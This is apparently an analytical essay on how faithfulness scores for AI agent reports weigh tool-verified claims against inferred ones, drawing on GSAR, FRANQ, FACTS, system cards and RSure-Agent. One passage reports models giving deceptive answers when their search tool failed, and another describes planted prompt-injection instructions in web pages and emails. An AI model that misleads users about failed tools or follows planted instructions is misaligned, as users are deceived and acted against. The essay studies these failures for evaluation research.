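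One experiment illustrates the difference with language models that had to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 steps. Each cell was on or off, and its next state depended only on itself and its two neighbours. The starting row and the rule completely determined the answer. The models quickly learned to predict the result of one rule and improved slowly on another, but they made no progress on a third. A context can therefore determine an answer that is far from obvious to the reader.

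Valid deduction is useful because it can tell an engineer something new without adding an observation. A thousand log lines may be enough to determine how many requests failed between 14:00 and 14:15, but someone has to count the failures to learn the total. The engineer can check that total by counting again, without querying the server. But if the log lost ten entries, every correct count of its lines will differ from the true number on the server by the same amount.

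### How an inference inherits doubt

The premises of a valid deduction guarantee its conclusion only if they are true. When they are doubtful, their doubts add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) defines the uncertainty U of a statement as 1 minus its probability and gives this limit for any valid argument:

U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n)

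Take the claim that an account is over its limit, again with invented probabilities:

| Premise | Probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The balance was 1,200 | 98% | 2% |
| The limit on file was 1,000 | 98% | 2% |
| That limit applied to this account on that day | 80% | 20% |
| Total | | 24% |

The conclusion is at least 76% probable. If the premises are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80, or about 77%, so assuming independence barely changes the result here. The true probability may be higher, because the account could be over its limit even if one premise is false, for example if the balance was really 1,100.

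The two figures that a tool can confirm contribute only 4 of the 24 points of doubt. The other 20 come from an assumption that the answer may not state, so an evaluator who checks both figures against the record would still leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

The more uncertain premises an argument has, the more uncertain its conclusion can be. In the encyclopedia's example, three premises with an uncertainty of 1/11 each allow an uncertainty of up to 3/11 in the conclusion, and a fourth such premise raises the limit to 4/11. Adams and Levine proved that the conclusion's uncertainty can reach this sum when the deduction needs all its premises. With 20 premises at 5% uncertainty each, the sum is 100%, so the argument no longer guarantees that the conclusion has any probability above zero.

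Doubt doesn't add up in this way when some premises are redundant. The encyclopedia describes an argument whose four premises have uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, which add up to 9/11. The conclusion doesn't need the most doubtful premise, and it needs only one of the two middle ones. A refined version of the theorem ignores the unnecessary premise and counts each middle one at half, which lowers the upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty to 3/11. So an agent that finds a second source for the same fact doesn't weaken its conclusion by citing both.

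This applies only to valid deductions. A guess can be wrong even when its premises are true. Suppose the premises behind the runaway-job theory have a 77% chance of being true, and a runaway job is the cause in 60% of the cases where they are. The probability that a runaway job is the cause is then 0.77 × 0.60, or about 46%, plus the probability that a premise is false and a runaway job is still the cause.

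### Reliability matters more than type

These calculations support weighting evidence by its reliability, which isn't quite the same as giving tools more weight than inferences. Suppose a temperature alarm sounds in 80% of cases when a server is overheating and in 20% of cases when it isn't. Its likelihood ratio is 4, so when it sounds, it raises a 20% probability of overheating to only 50%. Now suppose everyone agrees that the limit of 1,000 applied to the account above. The deduction then rests on two premises that are each 98% probable, so its conclusion is at least 96% probable. The inference that the account is over its limit is therefore much safer than the claim that the server overheated, even though that claim matches a tool's output.

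Reliability also varies within a type. A model's agreement with a well-known geographical fact is far stronger evidence than its agreement with a guess about node X. Even a good tool can leave a rare event in doubt: if the prior chance of a restart were 1% instead of 20%, the log entry with a likelihood ratio of 98 would raise it to only about 50%. Evidence type is a reasonable proxy for reliability when tools are accurate and the inferences are mostly guesses, but someone has to measure whether that is the case. Kamelhar describes GSAR's default weights as one credible choice and suggests calibrating them on a small set of human-graded claims.

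Dempster-Shafer theory, a framework for combining uncertain evidence, can discount unreliable sources. Each source distributes a total mass of 1 over the possible answers and can leave some of it uncommitted. An evaluator who considers a source reliable to degree α multiplies the mass on each specific answer by α and adds the remainder to the uncommitted mass. If a source puts 0.9 on a runaway job as the cause and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, a reliability of 0.7 changes these figures to 0.63 and 0.37, and the 0.27 taken from the runaway job doesn't count as evidence for another cause.

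Kamelhar calls GSAR an engineering simplification of this theory, with the weights in the role of the masses, and gives two reasons for not using the full version. First, the theory's rule for combining sources assumes that they are independent, but tool outputs from a single investigation are not. Second, the full calculation, or an explicit model of how the sources depend on each other, would take too much computation. The second reason is fairly convincing. The first is a real problem, but GSAR doesn't solve it either, because it adds up the weights of claims without correcting for dependence, so two false claims based on the same faulty sensor would both count in full.

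### FRANQ: estimating the probability instead

Fadeeva and colleagues take a different approach. Their method, FRANQ, has no fixed weight for each type of evidence and instead estimates how likely each claim is to be true. It begins by splitting that probability according to whether the claim is faithful to the retrieved passages:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true if unfaithful)

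This equation always holds. The approximation lies in the three estimates that go into it, since P(unfaithful) is just 1 minus P(faithful). For long answers, they are:

- **P(faithful):** the AlignScore of the claim against the passages.
- **P(true if faithful):** the probability that the model gave to the claim's words while it had the passages in its context. Fadeeva and colleagues include this because a model can copy something accurately from a passage and still answer the question wrongly.
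- **P(true if unfaithful):** the probability that the model gives to the same words when the passages are removed. A high value suggests that the model's trained knowledge supports the claim.

For short answers, FRANQ replaces the two word probabilities with measures of how much several sampled answers differ in meaning.

A word probability isn't yet a probability of truth. A true sentence can have a tiny word probability simply because there are many other ways to phrase it. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore calibrate the scores on labelled claims using isotonic regression. This finds the function f that never decreases as the raw score u rises and that minimises

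Σ (f(uᵢ) − factᵢ)²

where factᵢ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. In the main version of FRANQ, they fit one function on faithful claims and another on unfaithful claims, because the same raw score can mean different things in the two groups.

The earlier claim about the best time to harvest chestnuts had an AlignScore of 0.61. If the calibrated estimates were 0.97 for the faithful case and 0.85 for the unfaithful one (both invented), FRANQ would give 0.61 × 0.97 + 0.39 × 0.85, or 0.92. FRANQ doesn't have to classify the claim as either read or inferred.

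#### The data

To test FRANQ on long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues needed claims with separate labels for truth and faithfulness. They took the 44 questions that had produced the most unsupported claims in RAGTruth, an existing collection, and added 32 technical questions written by GPT-4. Four small models answered all 76 using three Wikipedia passages per question.

A version of GPT-4o with web search labelled the claims. Its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time, so people rechecked every claim with either of those labels. Rechecking raised label accuracy for Llama 3B Instruct from 78% to 91%. For short answers, the team used four existing question sets with known answers.

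#### The results

The table compares the PR-AUC of the separately calibrated version of FRANQ with that of the best non-FRANQ method. PR-AUC is higher when a method ranks false claims as more suspicious than true ones. A random ranking would score about the share of claims that are false.

| Answers | Model | FRANQ | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Llama 3B | 0.140 | 0.124 |
| Long | Falcon 3B | 0.173 | 0.162 |
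| Long | Llama 8B | 0.081 | 0.102 |
| Long | Gemma 4B | 0.090 | 0.112 |
| Short | Llama 3B | 0.631 | 0.629 |
| Short | Falcon 3B | 0.711 | 0.705 |
| Short | Llama 8B | 0.647 | 0.640 |
| Short | Gemma 12B | 0.496 | 0.474 |

FRANQ ranked first for all four models on short answers, though by small margins, and for two of the four on long answers. Another version, with both functions fitted on all the claims together, reached 0.150 on Gemma 4B but only 0.043 on Llama 8B, so no version did well throughout.

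The long-answer scores are low partly because only 5% to 6% of the claims were false, so random guessing would score about 0.06. The low rate of false claims also makes the comparison noisy, since only about 25 of the 500 claims in the Llama 8B test set would have been false.

Calibration had a clearer benefit. On Llama 3B's long answers, the average gap between the probability FRANQ assigned and the share of claims that were true fell from 0.44 without calibration to 0.03 with separate calibration. Fitting both functions on all the claims gave a similar gap of 0.02, so the reason to prefer separate calibration is how well it ranks claims.

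In another experiment, Fadeeva and colleagues replaced the AlignScore with a yes-or-no verdict, counting anything above 0.5 as faithful. For Llama 3B with separate calibration, PR-AUC fell from 0.140 to 0.111 on long answers and from 0.631 to 0.556 on short ones. A hard label cannot record that a claim is only partly supported, and GSAR's evidence types are also hard labels.

Fadeeva and colleagues also tested unreliable sources by having GPT-4o insert false dates, people and places into half of the passages. FRANQ scored 0.813 and tied for first, but for this test they changed how it judged faithful claims, using word probability calculated without the passages. The change makes sense because a model will tend to assign a high probability to a false date that is in its input. In practice, though, users would need to know that the sources were unreliable before making the change.

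FRANQ also needs access to the model's word probabilities and, for long answers, about 300 labelled claims to reach its best results. A more basic problem for agents is that it treats every unfaithful claim as recalled knowledge. If AlignScore wrongly scored the deduction that an account is over its limit as unfaithful, FRANQ would remove the balance and the limit from the context and measure the probability the model still assigns to the words, even though the model would have no basis for the deduction without those two numbers.

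## How accurate checked and inferred claims turn out to be

The extra weight a tool-verified claim deserves depends on how often verified and inferred claims are true. Most relevant tests compare models answering from memory with models that can search, so they measure the accuracy of recalled knowledge better than that of deductions or guesses.

### Answers from memory and answers with search

The FACTS suite tests both checked and inferred claims. In its memory test, models answer 2,104 short factual questions, such as the boiling point of triphosgene, without tools. In its search test, they answer 1,884 questions using the Brave search engine. Many of these take several steps, such as finding three Olympic boxers and adding up their birth years. Cheng and colleagues report how often each model was right when it answered, and how often it declined to answer.

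| Model | Memory: right when it answered | Memory: declined | Search: right when it answered | Search: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6% | 1.4% | 87.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 64.3% | 13.3% | 85.5% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4 | 63.6% | 7.9% | 79.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.6% | 67.6% | 87.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 35.5% | 14.0% | 88.2% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.3% | 5.1% | 76.5% | 21.5% |

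All 15 models in the suite were right more often on the search test than on the memory test. Their scores also varied much less on the search test, from 67% to 90%, compared with 18% to 78% from memory. An evaluator could therefore give searched claims from most of these models roughly the same weight, but not recalled claims.

The gap is probably smaller in everyday use. Cheng and colleagues kept a question in the memory test only if five open-weight models had all failed to answer it from memory, and they removed search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. The two tests also use different questions.

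How often a model declines to answer also matters, because a model that answers only when it is fairly sure makes fewer false claims. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Mythos 5.1 declined fewer closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Because the rate of declining can change between versions, a weight measured on one version may not suit the next.

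OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison, in which models answered the same prompts with browsing on and off. The prompts came from two public collections, LongFact (detailed answers about concepts or about specific people, places and things) and FActScore (biographies). OpenAI's o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten using its own browser. The percentages of false claims below come from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

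| Model | Prompts | False claims, browsing off | False claims, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Specific objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3 | Concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| o3 | Specific objects | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| o3 | Biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | Concepts | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| o4-mini | Specific objects | 9.6% | 4.1% |
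| o4-mini | Biographies | 37.7% | 5.1% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, which are full of dates and names that may appear only a few times in a model's training data. It made little difference to explanations of concepts, and o4-mini did slightly worse on them when browsing was on.

On biographies, browsing lowered the error rate by 18.5 percentage points for o3 but only 2.7 for GPT-5 Thinking. The relative benefit was nearly the same, since both models made about four times as many errors without browsing as with it.

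These rates cover whole answers, and an answer written with browsing on still contains some recalled and inferred claims, so the gap between claims the model looked up and claims it recalled may be larger than the table shows. But o3 checked the claims against the same web the models had browsed, so it could have accepted a falsehood that many pages repeat.

Errors were more common in answers to ordinary users' questions. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's were false. These figures are rough, because human reviewers agreed with the grading model on only 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grading model tended to find more real errors than the reviewers.

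Accuracy can depend more on the questions than on the model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 Thinking without web access answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly, so it was right about 58% of the time when it answered. The same model, also without browsing, was right about 96% of the time when writing biographies. One likely reason is that a model can choose which facts to include in a biography, while a SimpleQA question asks for one particular fact.

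Later system cards don't show whether the gap has kept shrinking. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing made errors in fewer than 1% of claims in each of five fields, including law, tax and current events. The 2026 cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra report errors on conversations where users had flagged a mistake, and don't compare results with and without browsing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. A per-claim average would therefore overstate the improvement for someone who needs the whole answer to be right.

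Search can also reduce accuracy. rivus' *GPQA Diamond* (2026) describes a test on 100 graduate-level science questions in which Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 93% to 90% with web search and GPT-5.2's fell from 75% to 68%. Differences of three and seven questions are weak evidence that search hurt, but there is no sign that it helped. Such questions mostly require reasoning from known principles, and a web page rarely contains the answer.

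### Checking with and without tools

A model can also review its own draft. In 2023, Huang and colleagues argued that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In CRITIC, a method from the same year, the model gets that feedback by checking its draft with tools, then revises the draft.

Self-checking does better in more recent results. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, models improved both when they reviewed their own work and when they consulted outside resources, but the gains from outside resources were steadier across datasets.

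*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models judge and revise their answers over several rounds. The models corrected more answers than they made wrong, but with each round they became worse at recognising the correct answers still under review. Selection probably explains part of this decline, because an answer leaves the process once the model approves it, so the correct answers that remain are the ones it has already misjudged. Larger models weren't consistently better at judging their own answers.

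Self-checking may even become less useful as models improve. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a 2026 study by Li, in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did, apparently because the stronger models' errors were deeper. The stronger models can still end up with fewer errors. In an invented example, a model that makes 30 errors and fixes 40% of them has 18 left, while one that makes 5 and fixes 20% has 4 left. But the second model's approval of its own draft is weak evidence that the draft is correct, because the model misses four of its five errors.

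Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RSure-Agent*, compared several kinds of check on the same tasks. They work on remote sensing agents, which answer questions about satellite and aerial images by calling tools that detect objects, measure areas or process temperature data. Using GPT-5 on the 248 tasks of a benchmark called EarthBench, they tried these four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Average tokens per question |
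|---|---|---|
| No check | 64.9% | 90,454 |
| The model judges from context whether each tool result is plausible | 65.3% | 125,322 |
| The model drafts an answer, checks it with tools and revises it (adapted from CRITIC) | 66.9% | 148,562 |
| RSure-Agent, in which the model checks each result against evidence of how the tool produced it | 68.1% | 107,860 |

Judging plausibility from context added one correct answer across 248 questions, checking the draft with tools added five, and RSure-Agent added eight. The differences are small, and Liu and colleagues adapted the competing methods to a field they weren't designed for. The order still makes sense, because the methods that gave the model new information did better than the one that only had it reassess the existing context.

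The gap between self-checks and tool checks has probably narrowed in absolute terms since 2023, because models now make fewer errors for either kind of check to find. OpenAI also trains its reasoning models to recognise their mistakes before they answer, so some self-checking happens before a draft appears. But none of these tests ran both kinds of check on the strongest models of late 2026.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) points out that checking with tools works only for tasks that have a suitable tool. For node X, one query can confirm the CPU reading. But to find out whether a runaway job caused the saturation, an engineer might have to stop the job and see whether CPU utilisation falls.

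### How much a second model's agreement is worth

When no tool is available, evaluators often ask another model. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of true and false statements.

On average, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.25, and both models accepted 13.3% of the false claims. If the two models in a pair were equally accurate, these averages would imply that each accepted about 29% of false claims. The second model would then accept about 46% of the false claims that the first had accepted, and catch just over half. If their errors were independent, it would catch 71%.

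In the worst case Gorbett and colleagues found, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes.

Linear probes are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. Using probes instead of written answers lowered the rate at which both readings accepted a false claim to 9.1%. The improvement came entirely from greater accuracy, because the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

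Choosing a second model from a different family helped little. With one type of probe, the error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an evaluator would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

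Some models give the same wrong answers for no obvious reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. For two related Llama models, the figure was 97%.

Large groups of models can share errors too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. All 37 answered incorrectly on 160 questions. If they had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 did. Some of those cases may be mistakes in the answer key, but an evaluator who trusted a unanimous vote would have no way to tell.

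A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. For n votes whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For the nine judge models with an average correlation of 0.39, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. More judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. At the correlation of 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues found for written answers, the limit would be 4.

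### How often tools and sources are wrong

A tool can run without reporting any problem and still return a false result. To see how often this happens, Liu and colleagues compared tool results from 1,229 recorded runs of remote sensing agents against expert reference solutions.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Tasks that relied on tool results | Of those, tasks with a wrong result | Of those, tasks where the error reached the final answer |
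|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarthBench | GPT-5 | 88.7% | 22.7% | 82.0% |
| ThinkGeo | GPT-4o | 91.7% | 41.3% | 91.5% |
| TerraLogic | GPT-4o | 88.1% | 39.8% | 93.2% |

Multiplying the last two columns shows that a wrong result spoiled 19% of tool-dependent tasks on EarthBench, 38% on ThinkGeo and 37% on TerraLogic. In one example, an agent asked a segmentation tool to outline small vehicles so it could measure their area. The outline also included a swimming pool, and the tool returned 507 square metres instead of the correct figure of about 33.

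These rates are the shares of tasks with at least one wrong tool result, so the error rate for single results is lower. If each task used five results with independent errors, the 22.7% on EarthBench would mean that about 5% of individual results were wrong, and the 41.3% on ThinkGeo would mean about 10%. The rates also don't apply to tools in general, because many remote sensing tools are trained models that interpret images. A database query that returns a stored balance can fail too, but it doesn't involve interpreting an image.

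Agents also misapply tools that work correctly. In one task, agents had to find the trend in annual average land temperature over the Ganges Delta from 2015 to 2020. One agent used only the image from 1 January of each year and obtained a rise of 0.58 degrees a year. RSure-Agent used all 161 images and obtained a fall of 1.45 degrees a year. The software computed both slopes correctly from its inputs, so a judge comparing either claim with the tool's output would have found a match.

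Search adds other ways to fail. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a February 2026 test with questions from BBC News reports in six languages. It lists three requirements for a correct answer: the question must be well formed, the search must find a relevant document, and the model must extract the right fact from it. A wrong name in the question can make the answer wrong even if every page is accurate.

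Errors from outdated pages are harder to measure. Cheng and colleagues kept only search questions whose answers human reviewers considered unlikely to change within five years. This makes grading easier but removes most questions for which an old page would give a false answer. Accuracy on questions about prices, office holders or software versions may therefore be lower than the 67% to 90% found in the search test.

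Models sometimes answer anyway when a tool doesn't work, but newer models are less likely to mislead the user when this happens. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, o3 gave a deceptive answer 61% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 11%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test in which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention that search was unavailable.

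Outsiders can also plant text in a web page or email that instructs an agent to do something its user didn't ask for. The security company Gray Swan tested this with 1,810 known attacks. When attackers had 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attempt succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. These rates measure only how often models follow planted instructions, so a model that followed none could still repeat a planted falsehood, as chatbots did with the hot dog ranking.

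### What RSure-Agent gained by checking each result

RSure-Agent treats a tool result as provisional until it passes a check. Each tool must return evidence of how it reached its result, such as the outlines of the objects it counted, the number of valid pixels or the formula it used. Ordinary software first confirms that the tool ran, that the required evidence is present and that the call doesn't repeat an earlier one. A verifier then compares the result with the image and the evidence. The verifier uses the same model as the agent but doesn't see the agent's earlier reasoning.

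The verifier accepts the result, rejects it or returns it for more evidence. Only accepted results go into the record, and the model writes its final answer from that record in a fresh context.

The verifier also receives a score for how well the tool has performed on similar tasks in the past:

r = (valid calls + 1) / (all calls + 2)

A call counts as valid if it ran normally and the agent's final answer to that task was correct. The added 1 and 2 keep a tool with few past calls from scoring 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues calculated the scores from 10,795 calls on 1,200 separate tasks. Their general perception tool scored 0.93 for detecting objects in counting tasks but only 0.32 for detecting changes between two images. A single weight for all tool output would hide that difference. The score also reflects the model's mistakes, because a correct tool result counts against the tool if the model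 then gets the final answer wrong.

With GPT-5, the full system improved final accuracy on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No verification | Verification | Verification and past scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarthBench | 64.9% | 66.9% | 68.1% |
| ThinkGeo | 21.1% | 22.5% | 23.6% |
| TerraLogic | 26.4% | 29.7% | 31.4% |

Wrong results also reached the final answer less often. Without verification, they did so in 93% to 97% of the tasks where they occurred, so GPT-5 rarely detected them unaided. With the full system, this fell to 70% to 76%. Most errors still got through, probably in part because the verifier and the agent are the same model, so an image that misleads one can also mislead the other.

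Passing the check didn't guarantee a correct answer either. The agent correctly answered only 47% of the 520 tasks in which the verifier requested more evidence and later accepted a result. One task was to find the average temperature over the Sahara from June to September, but the supplied images stopped in August. The tool averaged the available images correctly and the verifier accepted the result, but the agent chose the wrong option because it had no way to get the September data.

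Liu and colleagues also tested 11 models on 420 multiple-choice questions, comparing their accuracy when they answered directly from an image with their accuracy when they used RSure-Agent. All 11 did better with RSure-Agent, by 5.7 percentage points on average, and the weaker models usually gained most. Qwen3.5-122B rose from 69.3% to 82.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose only from 87.1% to 89.0%, a gain of eight questions. For a strong model on this kind of task, answering directly from the image was nearly as reliable as using tools and checking their results.

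### The difference in weight that these results support

One way to turn accuracy into a weight is to give each searched claim a weight of 1 and each recalled claim a weight equal to the accuracy of recalled claims divided by the accuracy of searched claims. An answer's score then estimates how many of its claims are true, relative to an answer made up entirely of searched claims.

| Test | Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search | Weight for recalled claims |
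|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | GPT-5 Thinking | 98.9% | 99.3% | 1.00 |
| FActScore | GPT-5 Thinking | 96.3% | 99.0% | 0.97 |
| FActScore | o3 | 75.8% | 94.3% | 0.80 |
| FACTS | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6% | 87.6% | 0.89 |
| FACTS | GPT-5 | 64.3% | 85.5% | 0.75 |
| FACTS | Claude 4.5 Opus | 35.5% | 88.2% | 0.40 |

In Basu's results for NabaOS, 98.7% of fully verified claims and 71.2% of ungrounded ones were correct, which would give ungrounded claims a weight of 0.72. When a strong model explains a familiar concept, there is little reason to give recalled claims less weight. For obscure names, dates and numbers, a weight between 0.75 and 0.9 suits the better models in the table, while Claude 4.5 Opus would need about 0.4. The models are about a year old or more, and the FACTS rows probably overstate the gap because of how Cheng and colleagues selected the questions.

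A difference in accuracy can matter even when the ratio is close to 1. GPT-5 Thinking's recalled claims in biographies would get a weight of 0.97, yet they were false nearly four times as often as its claims with browsing on. That difference may not matter in a casual summary, but in a medical or financial report, where one false claim can do serious harm, an organisation might reasonably choose a larger penalty or require a check.

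The results are also a reason not to give every tool-verified claim full weight. A stored reading from a dependable sensor may deserve full weight, but an image tool's judgment about what changed between two photographs doesn't, even if the answer repeats it exactly.

The weights in the table don't apply to guesses about causes, such as the runaway job on node X, because none of these tests measured them. They also don't apply to strict deductions, which are as reliable as their premises. An organisation that wants a weight for causal guesses could go back through old incident reports and count how many of the guesses proved right. If 70 out of 100 did, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish those guesses from claims that are right 90% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between 96% and 99%, the organisation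 would need to grade more than 400 claims of each type.

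## How different weights change a faithfulness score

The same weights can make a faithfulness score stricter or more lenient, depending on the formula that uses them. The main published example of such a formula is Kamelhar's GSAR, which Oracle now distributes in Locus, an open-source toolkit for building agents.

### GSAR's formula

In GSAR, the judge puts each claim into one of four classes:

- Grounded (G): the evidence supports the claim.
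- Ungrounded (U): nothing in the evidence supports it.
- Contradicted (X): something in the evidence conflicts with it.
- Complementary (K): the claim offers an alternative explanation that neither repeats nor conflicts with the others.

The judge also gives each claim an evidence type, and each type has a weight. If W(G) is the total weight of the grounded claims, and likewise for the other classes, the score is

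S = (W(G) + W(K)) / (W(G) + W(K) + W(U) + 0.5 × W(X))

Grounded and complementary claims appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they raise the score. Ungrounded and contradicted claims appear only in the denominator, so they lower it. The 0.5 is the default contradiction penalty, which can be set anywhere from 0 to 1. Ordinary software computes the score from the judge's labels, so operators can change the weights without changing the judge.

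The documentation for Kamelhar's method lists these default weights:

| Evidence type | Used for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tool match | A claim traceable to a row of tool output | 1.00 |
| Specific data | A value from a structured field | 0.95 |
| Signal match | The alert that started the investigation | 0.90 |
| Complementary finding | An alternative explanation | 0.85 |
| Synthesis | A combination of several agents' findings | 0.80 |
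| Negative evidence | The absence of a signal | 0.70 |
| Inference | A conclusion with no tool support | 0.60 |
| Domain | A fact from a textbook or operating manual | 0.60 |

The score determines what the system does next. At 0.80 or above, it sends the report on unchanged, which Kamelhar calls *proceed*. From 0.65 up to 0.80, a model rewrites the report using the existing evidence (*regenerate*), which takes one more model call. Below 0.65, the system revises its plan and sends agents to collect more evidence (*replan*), which typically costs ten to a hundred times as much as a rewrite. After two replans, it stops and marks the report as degraded.

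Kamelhar writes that a failed rewrite leads to a replan, but the printed algorithm has no such step and limits only the number of replans. It would therefore rewrite a report indefinitely if the score stayed between 0.65 and 0.80.

### Scoring the report on node X

The judge finds claims 1 and 2 (the CPU reading and the drop in requests) grounded, with weights of 1.00 and 0.95. Claim 3, the runaway job, is an ungrounded inference, and claim 5, that the saturation was transient, is a contradicted inference. Both have a weight of 0.60. Claim 4, the network event, is a complementary finding with a weight of 0.85. The score is therefore

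S = (1.00 + 0.95 + 0.85) / (1.00 + 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 2.80 / 3.70 = 0.757

With every weight set to 1, the same formula gives 3 / 4.5, or 0.667. A plain count of supported claims would give an even lower score. The table below starts with that count and adds GSAR's features one at a time.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that the evidence supports | 2 / 5 | 0.400 |
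| Count the complementary claim as supported | 3 / 5 | 0.600 |
| Count the contradicted claim as half a claim | 3 / 4.5 | 0.667 |
| Apply the weights for evidence types | 2.80 / 3.70 | 0.757 |

Only the last step uses evidence types. It raises the score because both claims that count against the report are inferences, the type of claim to which GSAR gives the lowest weight. The weights reduce the supported total by 7%, from 3 to 2.80, and the total against the report by 40%, from 1.5 to 0.90.

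Both 0.667 and 0.757 lead to a rewrite, so the weights don't change the outcome here, but different thresholds can. Oracle's *GSAR Typed Grounding*, a code example for Locus, includes a lenient profile with thresholds of 0.70 and 0.50 and a strict one with 0.95 and 0.85. At 0.757, the report on node X would go out unchanged under the lenient profile but trigger a new investigation under the strict one.

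The score also depends heavily on the class of claim 4. No reading shows a network event, so a judge could reasonably call the claim an ungrounded inference. The score would then fall to 1.95 / 3.45, or 0.565, and the system would replan. If the judge instead accepted the runaway job as another complementary finding, the score would rise to 3.65 / 3.95, or 0.924, and the report would go out with its false statement about transient saturation. The two guesses have about the same evidence and differ mainly in wording, with "likely" used for one and "also plausible" for the other.

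#### Why a contradiction costs less than a missing source

Kamelhar introduced the contradiction penalty so that nobody could improve a score by leaving contradicted claims out of the calculation. With a penalty of 0, claim 5 would drop out and the report would score 2.80 / 3.40, or 0.824, which is high enough to proceed. Any penalty above 0 at least partly prevents this.

But a penalty of 0.5 penalizes a contradicted claim half as much as an ungrounded claim of the same type. Suppose the log that contradicts claim 5 were missing. The claim would then be ungrounded, and the score would be 2.80 / 4.00, or 0.700. Finding the log would prove the claim false but raise the score to 0.757.

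A rewrite that deletes the unsupported guess but keeps the false claim scores 0.903, while one that deletes the false claim but keeps the guess scores 0.824. An engineer would probably prefer the second rewrite, because a guess labelled "likely" does less harm than a statement that the log disproves.

Even the maximum penalty of 1 only gives the two kinds of claim equal weight. A penalty of 2 would count a contradiction twice as heavily and lower the score for node X to 0.609. Kamelhar's proof that the score stays between 0 and 1 requires only that the penalty isn't negative, so there is no mathematical reason to cap the penalty at 1.

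### Only the ratio of the weights matters

A little algebra shows when typed weights raise a score and when they lower it. Call grounded and complementary claims "supported" and the rest "faulty", although an ungrounded claim may still be true. Let N be the number of supported claims and a their average weight. Let M be the number of faulty claims and b their average weight, counting each contradicted claim as half a claim in both. The supported weight is then aN and the faulty weight is bM, so

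S = aN / (aN + bM) = 1 / (1 + (b/a) × (M/N))

For node X, N is 3, M is 1.5, a is 0.933 and b is 0.60, which again gives 0.757.

The weights affect this formula's result only through the ratio b/a, so halving every weight changes nothing. If all the claims have the same type, the weights cancel out. Uniform weighting makes b/a equal to 1, so typed weighting raises the score when supported claims have a higher average weight than faulty ones, and lowers it when the reverse is true.

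A claim copied from a tool's output is easy to get right, so in most reports inferences will probably make up a larger share of the faulty claims than of the supported ones. In that case, GSAR's weights will produce a higher score than uniform weights would, even though they are meant to give inferences less credit.

The effect has limits. In terms of odds, the formula becomes

S / (1 − S) = (a/b) × (N/M)

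so typed weighting multiplies the odds of the uniform score by a/b. With weights between 0.60 and 1.00, that factor can't be lower than 0.6 or higher than about 1.67.

| Uniform score | Lowest possible typed score | Highest possible typed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.667 | 0.545 | 0.769 |
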